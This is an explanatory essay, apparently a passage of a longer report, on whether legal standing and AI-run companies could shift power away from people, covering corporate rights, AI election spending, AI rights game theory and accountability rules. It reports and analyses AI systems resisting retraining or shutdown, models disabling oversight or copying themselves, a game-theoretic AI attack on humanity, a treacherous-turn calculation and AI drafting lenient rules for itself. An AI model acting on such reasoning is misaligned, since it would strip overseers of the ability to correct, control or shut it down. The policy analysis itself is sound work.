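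### Lobbying

In his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), Justice John Paul Stevens explained why companies are good at getting laws that favour them. Large numbers of citizens find it hard to organise around a shared interest, whereas a company is already organised and passes the gains only to its owners. Suppose a new rule would bring one company $30 million and cost 10 million people $5 each, or $50 million in total. The company would pay up to $30 million to get the rule, but few people would spend an afternoon fighting a $5 loss.

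AI agents could read every bill in every state legislature and write to every official for less than the cost of one human lobbyist. People already send officials messages in bulk. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments on a 2017 plan to repeal internet regulations were fake. A campaign paid for by broadband companies produced millions of them, but a single student who opposed the repeal sent 7.7 million. Officials aren't supposed to count comments like votes, so a flood of them probably does more to hide real opinions than to decide the outcome.

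In the United States, professional lobbyists have to register and report what they are paid, and bribery is a crime. Neither rule stops an AI agent from lawfully making a very well-researched case to an official who hasn't heard any other arguments.

### How American companies gained constitutional rights

The US Constitution doesn't mention companies, but the Supreme Court has gradually extended many constitutional protections to them. In 1819, it ruled that New Hampshire couldn't rewrite Dartmouth College's charter, because the charter was a contract. States responded by reserving the power to amend the charters they granted. In 1886, the chief justice announced in a railroad case that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection applied to corporations, and said the Court didn't want to hear argument about it.

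Companies could own property and sue long before the railroad case of 1886, which gave them a constitutional right to equal treatment. Pluralistic, a blog by the writer Cory Doctorow, dates nonhuman "persons" in American law to that case. But Built In's *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?* points out that whether the law recognises something at all is a separate question from which rights it then has. It adds that courts have never had a single accepted theory of corporate personhood.

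In 1906, the Court ruled that companies had some protection against unreasonable searches but no right to refuse to incriminate themselves. An AI-run company therefore couldn't cite self-incrimination to withhold its agents' logs, which may be the best evidence against it.

In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court extended companies' freedom of speech. A nonprofit corporation of that name had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton, who was running for president in 2008, and wanted to offer it on cable television. Federal law banned corporations from using their own funds for broadcasts that mentioned a candidate within 30 days of a primary. The Court voted five to four to strike down the ban on independent corporate spending.

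The majority's two main reasons were that the government can't punish "associations of citizens" for political speech just because they have taken a corporate form, and that speech is equally valuable to voters whatever its source. The majority also thought the ban treated companies unequally, because it exempted media companies. A conglomerate that owned a television network could use it to promote its other businesses' interests, while a competitor without a network had to stay silent. Eight of the nine justices upheld rules that require political advertisers to disclose who they are.

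In *Hobby Lobby*, the family that owned a chain of craft shops objected on religious grounds to insuring employees for certain contraceptives. Leaving these out of the insurance would have cost the family's companies nearly $475 million a year. The Court ruled, again by five to four, that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act protected the companies. Congress could amend that act, so the decision would be easier to undo than *Citizens United*, which rests on the Constitution.

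### Would these rights cover a company with no people?

None of these cases involved a company without people, and the Court's reasoning in *Hobby Lobby* would give such a company very little protection. The majority described corporate personhood as a fiction whose purpose is "to provide protection for human beings". It added that corporations "cannot do anything at all" apart from the people who own, run and work for them. That was true in 2014, but software can now order stock and hire staff. A memberless LLC would have no owner whose religion a court could protect. It might keep some property rights, since its human employees and creditors would lose money if the government seized its assets.

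The reasoning in *Citizens United* is harder to limit to companies with human members. The argument that a company is an association of citizens fails when the company has no members. But if voters benefit from hearing a political advertisement whatever its source, they might benefit just as much when the source is software. Stevens observed that the majority had relied mainly on this benefit to listeners.

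A court could still limit the argument. In 2012, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on election spending by most foreign citizens, even though American voters might have wanted to hear from them. A judge could decide that software with no human owner is even further outside the political community than foreign citizens are. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being with free-speech rights has made the choice when a social media company lets an AI system decide which posts to remove.

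These doubts mostly disappear if the company has human shareholders. Stevens thought it unclear who is speaking when an ordinary corporation buys a political advertisement, since shareholders usually have little to do with its decisions. The majority protected the speech anyway. Ana's company would therefore probably keep its right to buy advertisements even if an AI agent wrote them and she never saw them.

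In 1986 the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that gradually loses all its people, in a story that Reyes retells. The Personless Corporation makes small widgets, grows, and sells shares to the public. It then buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and hands management to computers. It can still enforce its contracts, and it keeps supporting politicians who favour its business. Dan-Cohen's point was that the law would treat the company almost the same as before. Under today's rules a company normally can't buy back its last share, but Bayern's techniques for LLCs would produce much the same result.

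### Are corporate rights a warning about AI?

In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue that corporate rights are the best legal comparison for robot rights, and that the comparison is a reason to refuse robots rights. They think the most important effect of corporate rights has been to weaken workers, consumers and voters by giving the owners of capital more influence over politics. They argue that rights for machines would likewise protect the companies that build them, which could program their products to claim a right to be free from state interference. They also compare robot rights to gun rights, which they think American courts have put above public safety because people are attached to a technology.

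Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) similarly complains that the rich have long used corporate personhood to gain privileges and avoid blame. But *On the (in)applicability of corporate rights cases to digital minds* (O'Keefe, 2018) concludes that the history of corporate rights is probably not a useful analogy for giving rights to digital minds.

Both views can be right because they answer different questions. O'Keefe was studying how the law might protect the welfare of digital minds, and a company has no welfare of its own. Birhane and colleagues are concerned with who gains power, and there the comparison is close, since an AI-run company would use rights that companies already have. But their argument implies that refusing rights to robots would leave most of the problem unsolved.

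### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

The AI industry spent money on the 2026 US midterm elections through super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, or about $1.2 million per seat.

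The money came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it went towards elections.

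The results were poor. The networks spent more than $21 million on one New York primary, mostly to support Alex Bores, the co-author of a state AI safety law. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

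The money may still have bought influence, despite the lost elections. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. The candidates it backed there would probably have won anyway, but they may still feel grateful. Stevens had warned that a company seeking obedient politicians would do well to build long-term relationships with people already in office. A fair test would be how these politicians vote on AI laws over the next two years.

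The money may also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. An AI-run company could hide its spending in the same way.

Much of this money came from very rich people, who have had the right to spend unlimited sums independently since 1976 and didn't need corporate rights to do it. An AI-run company with no human owner would need those rights, so a ruling that *Citizens United* doesn't protect such companies would restrict it much more than it would restrict Andreessen.

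### When AI agents help to write the law

Companies could also gain influence if governments began to rely on AI to write and enforce laws. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes three roles that AI agents might take on. They would be subjects of the law in practice, because their actions can comply with it or break it. They would also use the law by making contracts and going to court, and they would help make and enforce it.

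AI systems have already begun to play the last role on a small scale. In 2023, a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates has said it plans to use AI to draft national laws, and the US Department of Transportation is reportedly planning to use it to draft regulations. Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to the document that guides Claude's behaviour.

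An agent that helps write the rules for AI agents could make those rules more lenient. Kolt's example is an AI system that drafts weak cryptocurrency regulations so that it or other agents can trade more freely. Even without conspiring, the agent that drafts a law and the agent that interprets it will share the same biases if both run on the same model, and few people may be in a position to notice. Laws could also become too long, or change too quickly, for people to follow.

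Kolt calls the result legal disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to take part in the legal system as independent agents. He compares this to the history of companies, which the law created and which later came to shape the law, sometimes for antisocial ends. Enforcement could also become too thorough. If AI agents detected every minor offence, people could no longer resist an unjust law by quietly breaking it.

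The examples so far show AI drafting laws, not deciding them. Human council members voted for the water-meter law and could repeal it. But legislators who pass whatever an AI system drafts have no more real control than company directors who sign whatever it proposes. How often legislators reject or rewrite AI drafts would be a better measure of disempowerment than how many drafts AI produces.

### How Britain took power back from the East India Company

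The English East India Company, a rival of the Dutch company that Harari cites, shows how much power a company can gain and how slowly a state may respond. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. It hired soldiers to guard its trading posts, and in 1757 its army defeated the ruler of Bengal. In 1765, after the company won another victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes from Bengal and two neighbouring regions. Those taxes paid for more soldiers, and by the early nineteenth century it had roughly 200,000.

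It also bought influence at home. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that it had spent large sums bribing politicians, and many members of Parliament later owned its shares. But the company came to rule India because it had an army and the power to tax, not because it lobbied or outcompeted other merchants.

Parliament began to take control when the company ran short of money. Bengal suffered a famine in 1770, and by 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy and asked for a loan. Parliament agreed, but in 1773 it passed a law that gave the government some say in how the company ruled. In 1784 it created a board to supervise the company's political decisions, and in 1813 and 1833 it ended the company's trading monopolies. After a major rebellion in India, Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown in 1858, 93 years after the company had gained the right to tax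 Bengal. The company dissolved in 1874.

Parliament had an advantage that modern governments mostly lack, because for much of this period the company had to renew its charter every 20 years. A modern company normally exists until somebody dissolves it. Taking power from the company also didn't return it to the Indians the company had ruled. They came under a foreign government, which they couldn't vote out either.

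### What governments still control

As Milei pointed out in his reply to Harari, a modern company has none of the powers of a state. The government can tax a company's profits, send police to enforce a court order, and change the law the company exists under. An AI-run company worth $1 trillion would still need public courts and police to collect its debts and protect its warehouses.

Companies also can't vote, with a few exceptions. Some towns in Delaware have let companies that own property vote in local elections. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, Delaware, one property manager reportedly voted 31 times through 31 companies. The city later closed the loophole. If the loophole had stayed open, anyone with cheap software for forming companies and enough small plots of land could have outvoted the residents.

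These powers protect people only if officials are willing to use them. Carvalho argues that economic and political elites have always depended on ordinary people to work and fight, and that AI and robots could end this dependence. Leaders would then have less reason to maintain public education or support an income for people who lose their jobs. He also expects the largest AI developers to become partners of the security services, which would give governments a reason to protect those developers.

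Carvalho's argument is about a small group of people using AI to rule everyone else, a danger he calls "Humans vs Humans". That would still leave most people without power, and it would be hard to reverse because a strike or a refusal to serve in the army would no longer harm the rulers much. For now, companies need workers, and politicians who want to stay in office need voters, as the AI industry's candidates found in November.

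## Does legal standing make human loss of power more likely?

Legal standing would probably make a loss of human power more likely if it let AI systems hold wealth that no person could take back. It would make much less difference if people still owned the companies, because AI agents can already do business through their owners. Some scholars argue that legal rights for AI would make people safer, since an AI system that can own property and make contracts has more to gain from trade than from conflict. Their argument is mainly about sudden, violent conflict, so even if it is correct, people could still lose power gradually.

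### What can an AI agent do without legal standing?

An AI agent that can't sign a lease could still rent a building full of computers by paying a person to sign for it. The agent would get its computers, and the landlord would have a tenant to sue. Bayern had this kind of arrangement in mind when he argued that a company with no humans gives software little that it couldn't get from a willing collaborator. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) support legal rights for AI systems, but they also think a reasonably capable system could gain resources without them, by persuading people to help it or by making them promises.

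Most agents don't have to look for someone like Ben. Ana's agent, for example, can buy drones and hire mechanics in her company's name, because the company already has all the necessary rights.

AI developers also claim constitutional protection for what their systems produce. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describe a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself. The company argued that its users had a free-speech right to receive its chatbot's words. A federal judge in Florida did not accept that argument in May 2025. This year, Elon Musk's company xAI told a court in Colorado that the output of its chatbot Grok is protected speech. If a court agreed, the protection would come through a company that people own, and Grok would still have no rights.

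Relying on Ben becomes riskier as the agent gets richer. If he holds the agent's money in his own bank account and decides to keep it, the agent can't sue him. Suppose it pays him $50,000 a year and he expects the job to last ten years. Once the account holds more than $500,000, he would gain more by taking the money than by staying honest. The agent could divide $10 million among 20 people like Ben, but then any of them could steal its money or go to the police.

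The law gives an AI system's owner even more power than Ben has. Salib and Goldstein point out that the owner can delete the system, forbid it from making a deal and take whatever it earns.

### What does a company without an owner add?

A company that no human owns or controls would solve the agent's problem with Ben. The company would own the money, so nobody could lawfully withdraw it for themselves. It could sue a supplier that took payment and delivered nothing, and it could outlast everyone who helped set it up. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that raises its own funds, pays for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Without a company, the owner's heirs could claim the money and switch the system off. If the owner had left everything to a memberless LLC, the heirs would have no shares to inherit.

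An ordinary company provides some of this. Ana's company can sue and continue after her death, but while she lives she can sell the drones and close the business. Most of the extra danger therefore comes from having no owner. Delaware's draft keeps an owner who can replace the AI manager, while Argentina's bill, as Milei describes it, may not.

Legal standing can also help the people an AI system harms. Leibo and colleagues compare an ownerless AI system to a ship whose owner is abroad or hiding behind shell companies. Maritime law lets a court treat the ship itself as the defendant, seize it and sell it to pay the victim. They suggest that courts could similarly take an AI system's money or "arrest" its software. Taking the money seems more practical, because software, unlike a ship, can have copies in many countries.

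### The slippery slope

Hoel and Aguirre argue that almost any rights for AI would lead to more rights. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) explains the argument for general readers. In Hoel's view, rights exist to free their holders from control, so giving rights to AI systems means losing control of them. Some systems would then use their rights to get others, until they had nearly everything a human being has.

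He gives two reasons why AI systems would get further than companies have. People find it much easier to see an AI system as a person than to see a company as one, and AI systems can argue for their own rights. They are also easy to copy, which would make giving them the vote disastrous. If a single system doubled 28 times, there would be about 268 million copies, more than the roughly 155 million Americans who voted in the 2024 presidential election.

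Hoel writes that an AI system that runs a company inherits all of the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. He calls AI-run companies a "massive shortcut" because companies have already gained these rights over centuries. He thinks Delaware could start the slide toward human loss of power in 2027.

Hoel's description overstates what Delaware's draft would do. The rights would belong to the company, and its owner could dismiss the AI manager. The description fits a company with no human owner much better, because only the AI would be there to use the company's rights.

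### How strong is the evidence for a slope?

The history of companies gives the argument some support. Pluralistic describes corporate personhood as having "monotonically expanded" since the late nineteenth century, meaning it has grown without ever shrinking. It has expanded overall, but there have been setbacks. In 1990, the Supreme Court upheld a Michigan ban on independent election spending by companies, and it didn't overrule that decision until *Citizens United* 20 years later. Salib and Goldstein also cite a 2020 ruling that foreign organisations operating abroad have no free-speech rights under the US Constitution.

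Companies can vote in only a few unusual elections, such as those for some of Hong Kong's legislative seats. This is good evidence that property and contract rights don't automatically lead to full citizenship. It is less reassuring about whether AI systems with those rights would gain power over people, because companies have gained a great deal of political influence without voting.

Other legal persons have gained even less. Courts have long treated ships as defendants, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, but neither ships nor the river can vote or pay for political advertisements. Leibo and colleagues think a society could likewise make an AI system punishable without letting it vote. Hoel could rightly reply that a river can't campaign for more rights, but an AI system might. People already become attached to chatbots, and AI models out-argued elite human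 debaters in an experiment.

However, AI systems might campaign for rights even if they started with none. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes AI agents whose goals differ from those of the people who control them. Because those people could modify the agents or shut them down at any time, the agents would have good reason to escape or ask for more freedom. If this is right, refusing them rights wouldn't stop them from campaigning, but it would leave them with less money to do so.

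The law doesn't seem to be moving towards AI rights so far. At least four US states have banned AI personhood, although Hoel and Aguirre call the situation unstable. Researchers could test part of their argument by asking people, before and after they do business with an AI-run company, whether AI should have further rights.

Rights also don't always prevent control. Governments can quarantine a person with a dangerous infection, even though that person has full human rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* argues that American law would similarly allow a mandatory off-switch for dangerous AI systems, even if courts recognised those systems as natural persons. Officials would suspend the system and store its software and memory so they could restart it later. They would find permanent deletion harder to justify. This is a good answer to Hoel's claim about what rights are for, but building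 a switch that works on every copy remains a practical problem.

### Why both sides might attack

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, reach the opposite conclusion from Hoel. They use game theory to argue that AI systems are more dangerous without rights. Their argument is about future systems that have goals people don't want, can plan around what others will do, and are roughly as capable as people. Such a system might win a fight against humanity but couldn't be sure of it.

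Under current law, this system would be its developer's property. The developer would want to retrain it or replace it with one that served the company better. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it would have a reason to resist. If it did, the police and perhaps the army would side with the developer.

In the model, people and the AI system each choose whether to attack. People attack by shutting the system down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI system attacks by permanently taking away people's ability to stop it. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

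| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever people do, and the same is true of people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

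Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Giving it only a right not to be deleted might not help either. People could still make it work for them, but only if they treated it well enough that it preferred obeying to fighting. In the model, this means leaving the AI with more than 1,000. People would also have to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. Both conditions can hold only if there is more than 4,000 to share, which is true if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 but not if it is worth 3,999.

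The AI also might not believe people's promise to protect it. People would have to give something up to keep that promise, so they would be tempted to break it later. If they expected the AI to grow stronger, they might also prefer to attack it while they could still win.

### How trade could change the result

A contract between humans and AI systems not to attack each other wouldn't work, because the winner of a war could close the courts that would enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make many small, ordinary contracts, such as designing a vaccine in return for computing power. If either side broke its promise, the other could sue for the price and would still be around to collect it. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who deliberately damaged it.

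Each completed trade in the model is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful attack. At one trade a day, this would take about four and a half years. Peace is then better than war for both sides, and they keep gaining for as long as they trade.

This calculation depends on the odd assumption that a successful attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, whenever it attacks, and so loses everything it earned from earlier trades. An AI system that had bought a data centre would presumably still have it after winning a war. If attackers can keep their earlier gains, only the trades they still expect to make can deter them.

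Salib and Goldstein also ignore the possibility that the two sides value future trades less than present ones. They say that including this would generally just mean more trades would be needed, but if the future counts for too little, no number of trades is enough. Suppose there is a fixed chance *p* after each trade that the relationship ends for some outside reason. The expected value of all the trades is then 3/*p*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *p* is below 0.06%. At that limit, the chance of the relationship ending each year is about 20% with daily trades and about 0.7% with monthly trades.

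### Would each side trust the other?

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, peace isn't guaranteed. If the AI expects people to attack, it does better by attacking too, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. The game now has two stable outcomes, one where both sides trade and one where both attack.

The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. Suppose trade is worth *V* to each side, and the AI thinks people will choose to trade with probability *q*. It expects *qV* from trading and 4,000*q* + 1,000 from attacking, so trading is better if *q* is greater than 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

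| Value of trade to each side | How sure each side must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 20,000 | 6% |

A slight advantage of trade over conflict does almost nothing to keep the peace, while a large one makes peace fairly easy to keep. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant AI systems legal rights before the systems become dangerous. People could still exploit the systems at that stage, so giving up some of the profit would be a convincing sign that people meant to cooperate.

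There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914. Unlike the people in these cases, AI systems might be able to copy themselves and do without the other side's workers, so the evidence may not apply to them.

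### What if AI becomes much stronger?

AI systems have an incentive to trade with people only while people have something to sell. Comparative advantage can keep human work useful even if AI is better at everything, but Salib and Goldstein show that this depends on which resource the AI is short of. They imagine a system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, it has to compete with people for it. They concede that the system would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

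The terms of a peaceful agreement also depend on who would win a war. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more than that. But if the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it would expect 72% from a war and people would expect 8%. Both sides would still prefer peace, but people would end up with between 8% and 28% of all resources.

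The model can therefore predict peace in a world where people have lost most of their wealth and influence. That outcome is much better than a war they would probably lose, but it is close to the gradual disempowerment that worries other researchers.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights could also make a later war worse, if an AI system used its earnings to become so strong that it no longer needed or feared people. They think the benefits would probably be larger, partly because their model treats war without rights as practically certain. Suppose rights cut the chance of war from 100% to 20%, but raised the chance that people would lose it from 50% to 90%. The overall chance of defeat would fall from 50% to 18%. If rights instead cut the chance of war from 10% to 6%, with the same chances of losing, the overall chance of defeat would rise slightly, from 5% to 5.4%. The case for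 rights is therefore much stronger if war is likely without them.

Today's AI systems provide little evidence either way. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which models facing replacement tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves elsewhere. These results support their view that AI systems may resist losing their goals. But they consider current systems too weak to compete seriously with humanity, so nobody has yet observed the conflict they model.

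Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights to keep AI systems from becoming too strong. These duties would bar AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. People could also develop ways to destroy things an AI system would want, such as the factories that make advanced chips, so that it would gain less by attacking. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves, a right to improve themselves or broad privacy rights. Hoel, who reaches a different conclusion, also worries about copying.

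### Companies run by AI and owned by people

Salib and Goldstein later worked with the law professor Yonathan Arbel on the A-corp, a company that AI agents run and people own. It is meant to solve the problem that courts can't punish an AI agent if they can't tell which one acted. *How to Count AIs* gives the example of a homeowner who lets an AI agent speed up her internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because her network has been using a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

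An A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and only actions carrying it would legally count as the company's. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could let other agents use it for limited purposes, such as ordering parts but not borrowing money. If an agent signed a harmful contract, a court could trace the certificate to the company and then to its owner.

The owner may have done nothing wrong, so the proposal is also meant to influence the AI agents directly. *How to Count AIs* compares them to employees. If a Walmart employee committed murder, the law would be much less effective if it could punish only Walmart. An AI agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. A fine would leave less for the agents to use, so they would have a reason to obey the law even if they didn't care about the law itself.

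The AI manager would also have a reason to be careful about which agents it trusted. If Ana's drone company were an A-corp and its manager gave full access to an agent with different goals, that agent could spend the company's money on its own goals. Companies that often made this mistake would run out of money and close. *How to Count AIs* predicts that the surviving companies would behave like single agents with consistent goals, which would let courts punish them effectively.

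This kind of selection favours well-organised companies, but they may still have bad goals. A company that consistently cheated its customers would survive if it made enough money and seldom got caught. Selection might also be slow, since an owner can keep an unprofitable company open, as Andon Labs has done with its gift shop.

The two ways of keeping an A-corp under control also conflict. The more easily Ana can take money out of the company, the less its AI manager has to lose from a fine, but guaranteeing that the manager could keep the money would reduce Ana's control. An A-corp whose owner could withdraw everything would also do little to prevent the war in Salib and Goldstein's model, because the AI would have no secure property of its own.

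### Could an A-corp turn against people?

An AI manager might obey the law while its A-corp was small and then break it once the A-corp was strong enough to seize power. Researchers call this a treacherous turn. The risk of losing the A-corp's resources would deter the manager only while success was unlikely. Suppose the A-corp has $1 billion, which it would lose if the attempt failed, and success would be worth $50 billion. With a 1% chance of success, the expected gain is $0.5 billion and the expected loss is $0.99 billion, so the manager does better by obeying the law. With a 3% chance, the expected gain is $1.5 billion and the expected loss is $0.97 billion, so the manager does better by trying to seize power.

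Salib and Goldstein have a partial answer in their work on AI rights. They think an AI system would have to be extremely powerful before it could attack people and lose almost nothing, and that people could ensure it would lose a lot even without a perfect off-switch. They also think people would quickly override AI rights after a serious attack, but that would help only if the first attack failed.

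A-corps could also become so rich that they, or the people who owned them, dominated everyone else. Human ownership would keep the profits legally in human hands but wouldn't spread them widely, since a small part of the population owns most shares today. Voters could spread the money through taxes. Suppose American A-corps made $20 trillion a year in profit and Congress taxed it at 20%. The government would collect $4 trillion a year, or about $11,800 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people.

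AI systems wouldn't need votes to do business under such a tax. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments already tax foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote, but rarely so heavily that trading with them stops being worthwhile. They take no firm view on whether AI systems should have political rights. If voting were limited to people, voters could in principle raise the tax whenever A-corps became too powerful.

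This plan depends on voters keeping real influence, and A-corps would have a strong reason to spend money opposing the tax. The duty not to buy political influence might stop them, but American courts could strike it down. *Citizens United* would probably protect an A-corp's political advertising, because the company would have human owners.

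## Which rules would keep people in control of AI-run companies?

People would keep more control if the law required every company to have a human who could actually stop it, and required banks and suppliers to check for that human before doing business with it. Bans on AI personhood, which several US states have passed, would achieve much less, because software can run a company without being a legal person.

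### Bans on AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 statute provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant AI legal personhood or recognize it. All three laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, so legislators may have been as concerned about personhood for rivers as about personhood for AI.

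Suppose Ana's drone company is an Idaho LLC, and she lets an AI agent manage it. Idaho made the LLC a legal person when Ana registered it, without making the agent one, and the ban doesn't address who makes an LLC's decisions. Markovic makes the same point about M-corps, which would be ordinary companies with software in charge.

A court might apply a ban to a company with no members. LoPucki describes putting an algorithm in control of an LLC as a way to give the algorithm legal personhood, and a judge who agreed could decide that the arrangement evades the ban. That argument would be much weaker if Ana still owned the company. The bans therefore block part of the strong form of the second link but not the weak form. Utah's wording may also matter if another country makes an AI system a legal person, since Utah's courts couldn't recognise that status.

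Some campaigners want to go further. *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a wide range of political and civil organisations have endorsed. It opposes both legal personhood for AI and designing AI systems that would deserve it. Hoel and Aguirre similarly want developers to build "qualiaphobic" neural networks, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. This would weaken the moral case for AI rights, but scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. Even a system with no consciousness could presumably still run a company.

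ECGI's *Personhood for AI coming to a jurisdiction near you* suggests a status between a ban and full corporate rights. A business with almost no human involvement could be sued and could buy insurance, but might have no other rights. If its drone hit a truck, the truck's owner could claim on the insurance, but the business couldn't buy a warehouse or sue its rivals. However, a business that can't own money can't pay an insurance premium, so a human sponsor would have to pay it, or the law would have to let the business hold some money.

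### A human with real control

Hoel and Aguirre would require every company formed or doing business in a jurisdiction to name at least one human who really controls it and answers for its conduct. The rule would outlaw Bayern's memberless LLC and his pair of companies that own each other. If the human sometimes overruled the AI manager, it would also weaken the first link.

They concede that they don't know how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human. LoPucki's nominee directors are an extreme example. A nominee with 4,000 companies who worked 2,000 hours a year would have half an hour for each one. If the law allowed ten companies per person, the nominee would have 200 hours for each. A group that wanted 1,000 companies would then need 100 people, any of whom might go to the police. Making nominees personally liable would also deter some, though not those who had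 nothing to lose.

Regulators could test whether a company's owner really controls it. Ana has control if she can dismiss the AI agent, block the company's bank account and ground its drones without the agent's help. An inspector could arrive unannounced and ask her to do all three. A nominee who had never seen the passwords would fail. Passing wouldn't guarantee that an owner would ever use these powers.

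The law could also look for a human behind the nominee. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that Australia's definition of a company officer includes anyone who can significantly affect the company's financial standing. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, similarly expects countries to identify a company's beneficial owner. Knobel warns in *Beneficial ownership definitions* that most such definitions depend on shareholdings or voting rights, although people can control a company without either.

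Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company who is the beneficial owner* (2025) explains why AI makes it harder to identify who controls a company. Suppose John sets up two companies that own each other. No human appears in the chain of ownership, but investigators can still identify John as the person in control because he manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts. If an AI system makes the decisions instead, in ways John can't predict, he no longer controls the companies. In the hardest case, John only asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides to set up companies that he has never owned.

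Tax Justice Network would also count anyone who benefits financially from the company, as Colombia already does with people entitled to dividends. Courts could then hold at least one human liable. Suppose an AI-run company has $15,000 and owes $200,000 for a damaged truck, but has paid John $150,000 over the years. If a court could make John return that money, the truck's owner would collect $165,000. The rule would fail for a company that had never paid anybody, such as one that a dying millionaire had set up to spend its profits on a cause. Only requiring human control would prevent such a company from operating.

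### Registering AI agents

Hoel and Aguirre also want a national registry that gives every AI agent an identity number, like a car's licence plate, and links the agent to a human supervisor. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Estonia expects to be the first country to introduce such numbers. The numbers would let people use an agent without giving it their whole digital identity.

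Estonia has since narrowed the plan. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), only individuals could register agents at first, and only one each, so the register wouldn't yet help identify AI-run companies. Experts also warned that the plan could create security risks and fail to meet its goals.

An identity number shows who is behind an agent, but a supplier also needs to know what the agent has permission to buy. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) describes a scheme from GLEIF, the foundation that oversees an international system of identity codes for companies. The scheme would let businesses check who sent an agent, what it is allowed to do and for how long. The A-corp registry proposed in *How to Count AIs* would let them check the same things, and the law would eventually require them to do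 so.

Suppose Ana's company is an A-corp, and its AI manager puts another agent in charge of buying parts. The agent has a private key, which is a secret code for signing orders. The registry publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. The registry also lists the agent's limits: drone parts only, up to $10,000 per order, until 31 December. In November, the agent orders $8,400 of rotors.

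1. The agent sends the supplier a signed order with the company's registration number.
2. The supplier's software finds the company in the registry and uses the public key to check the signature.
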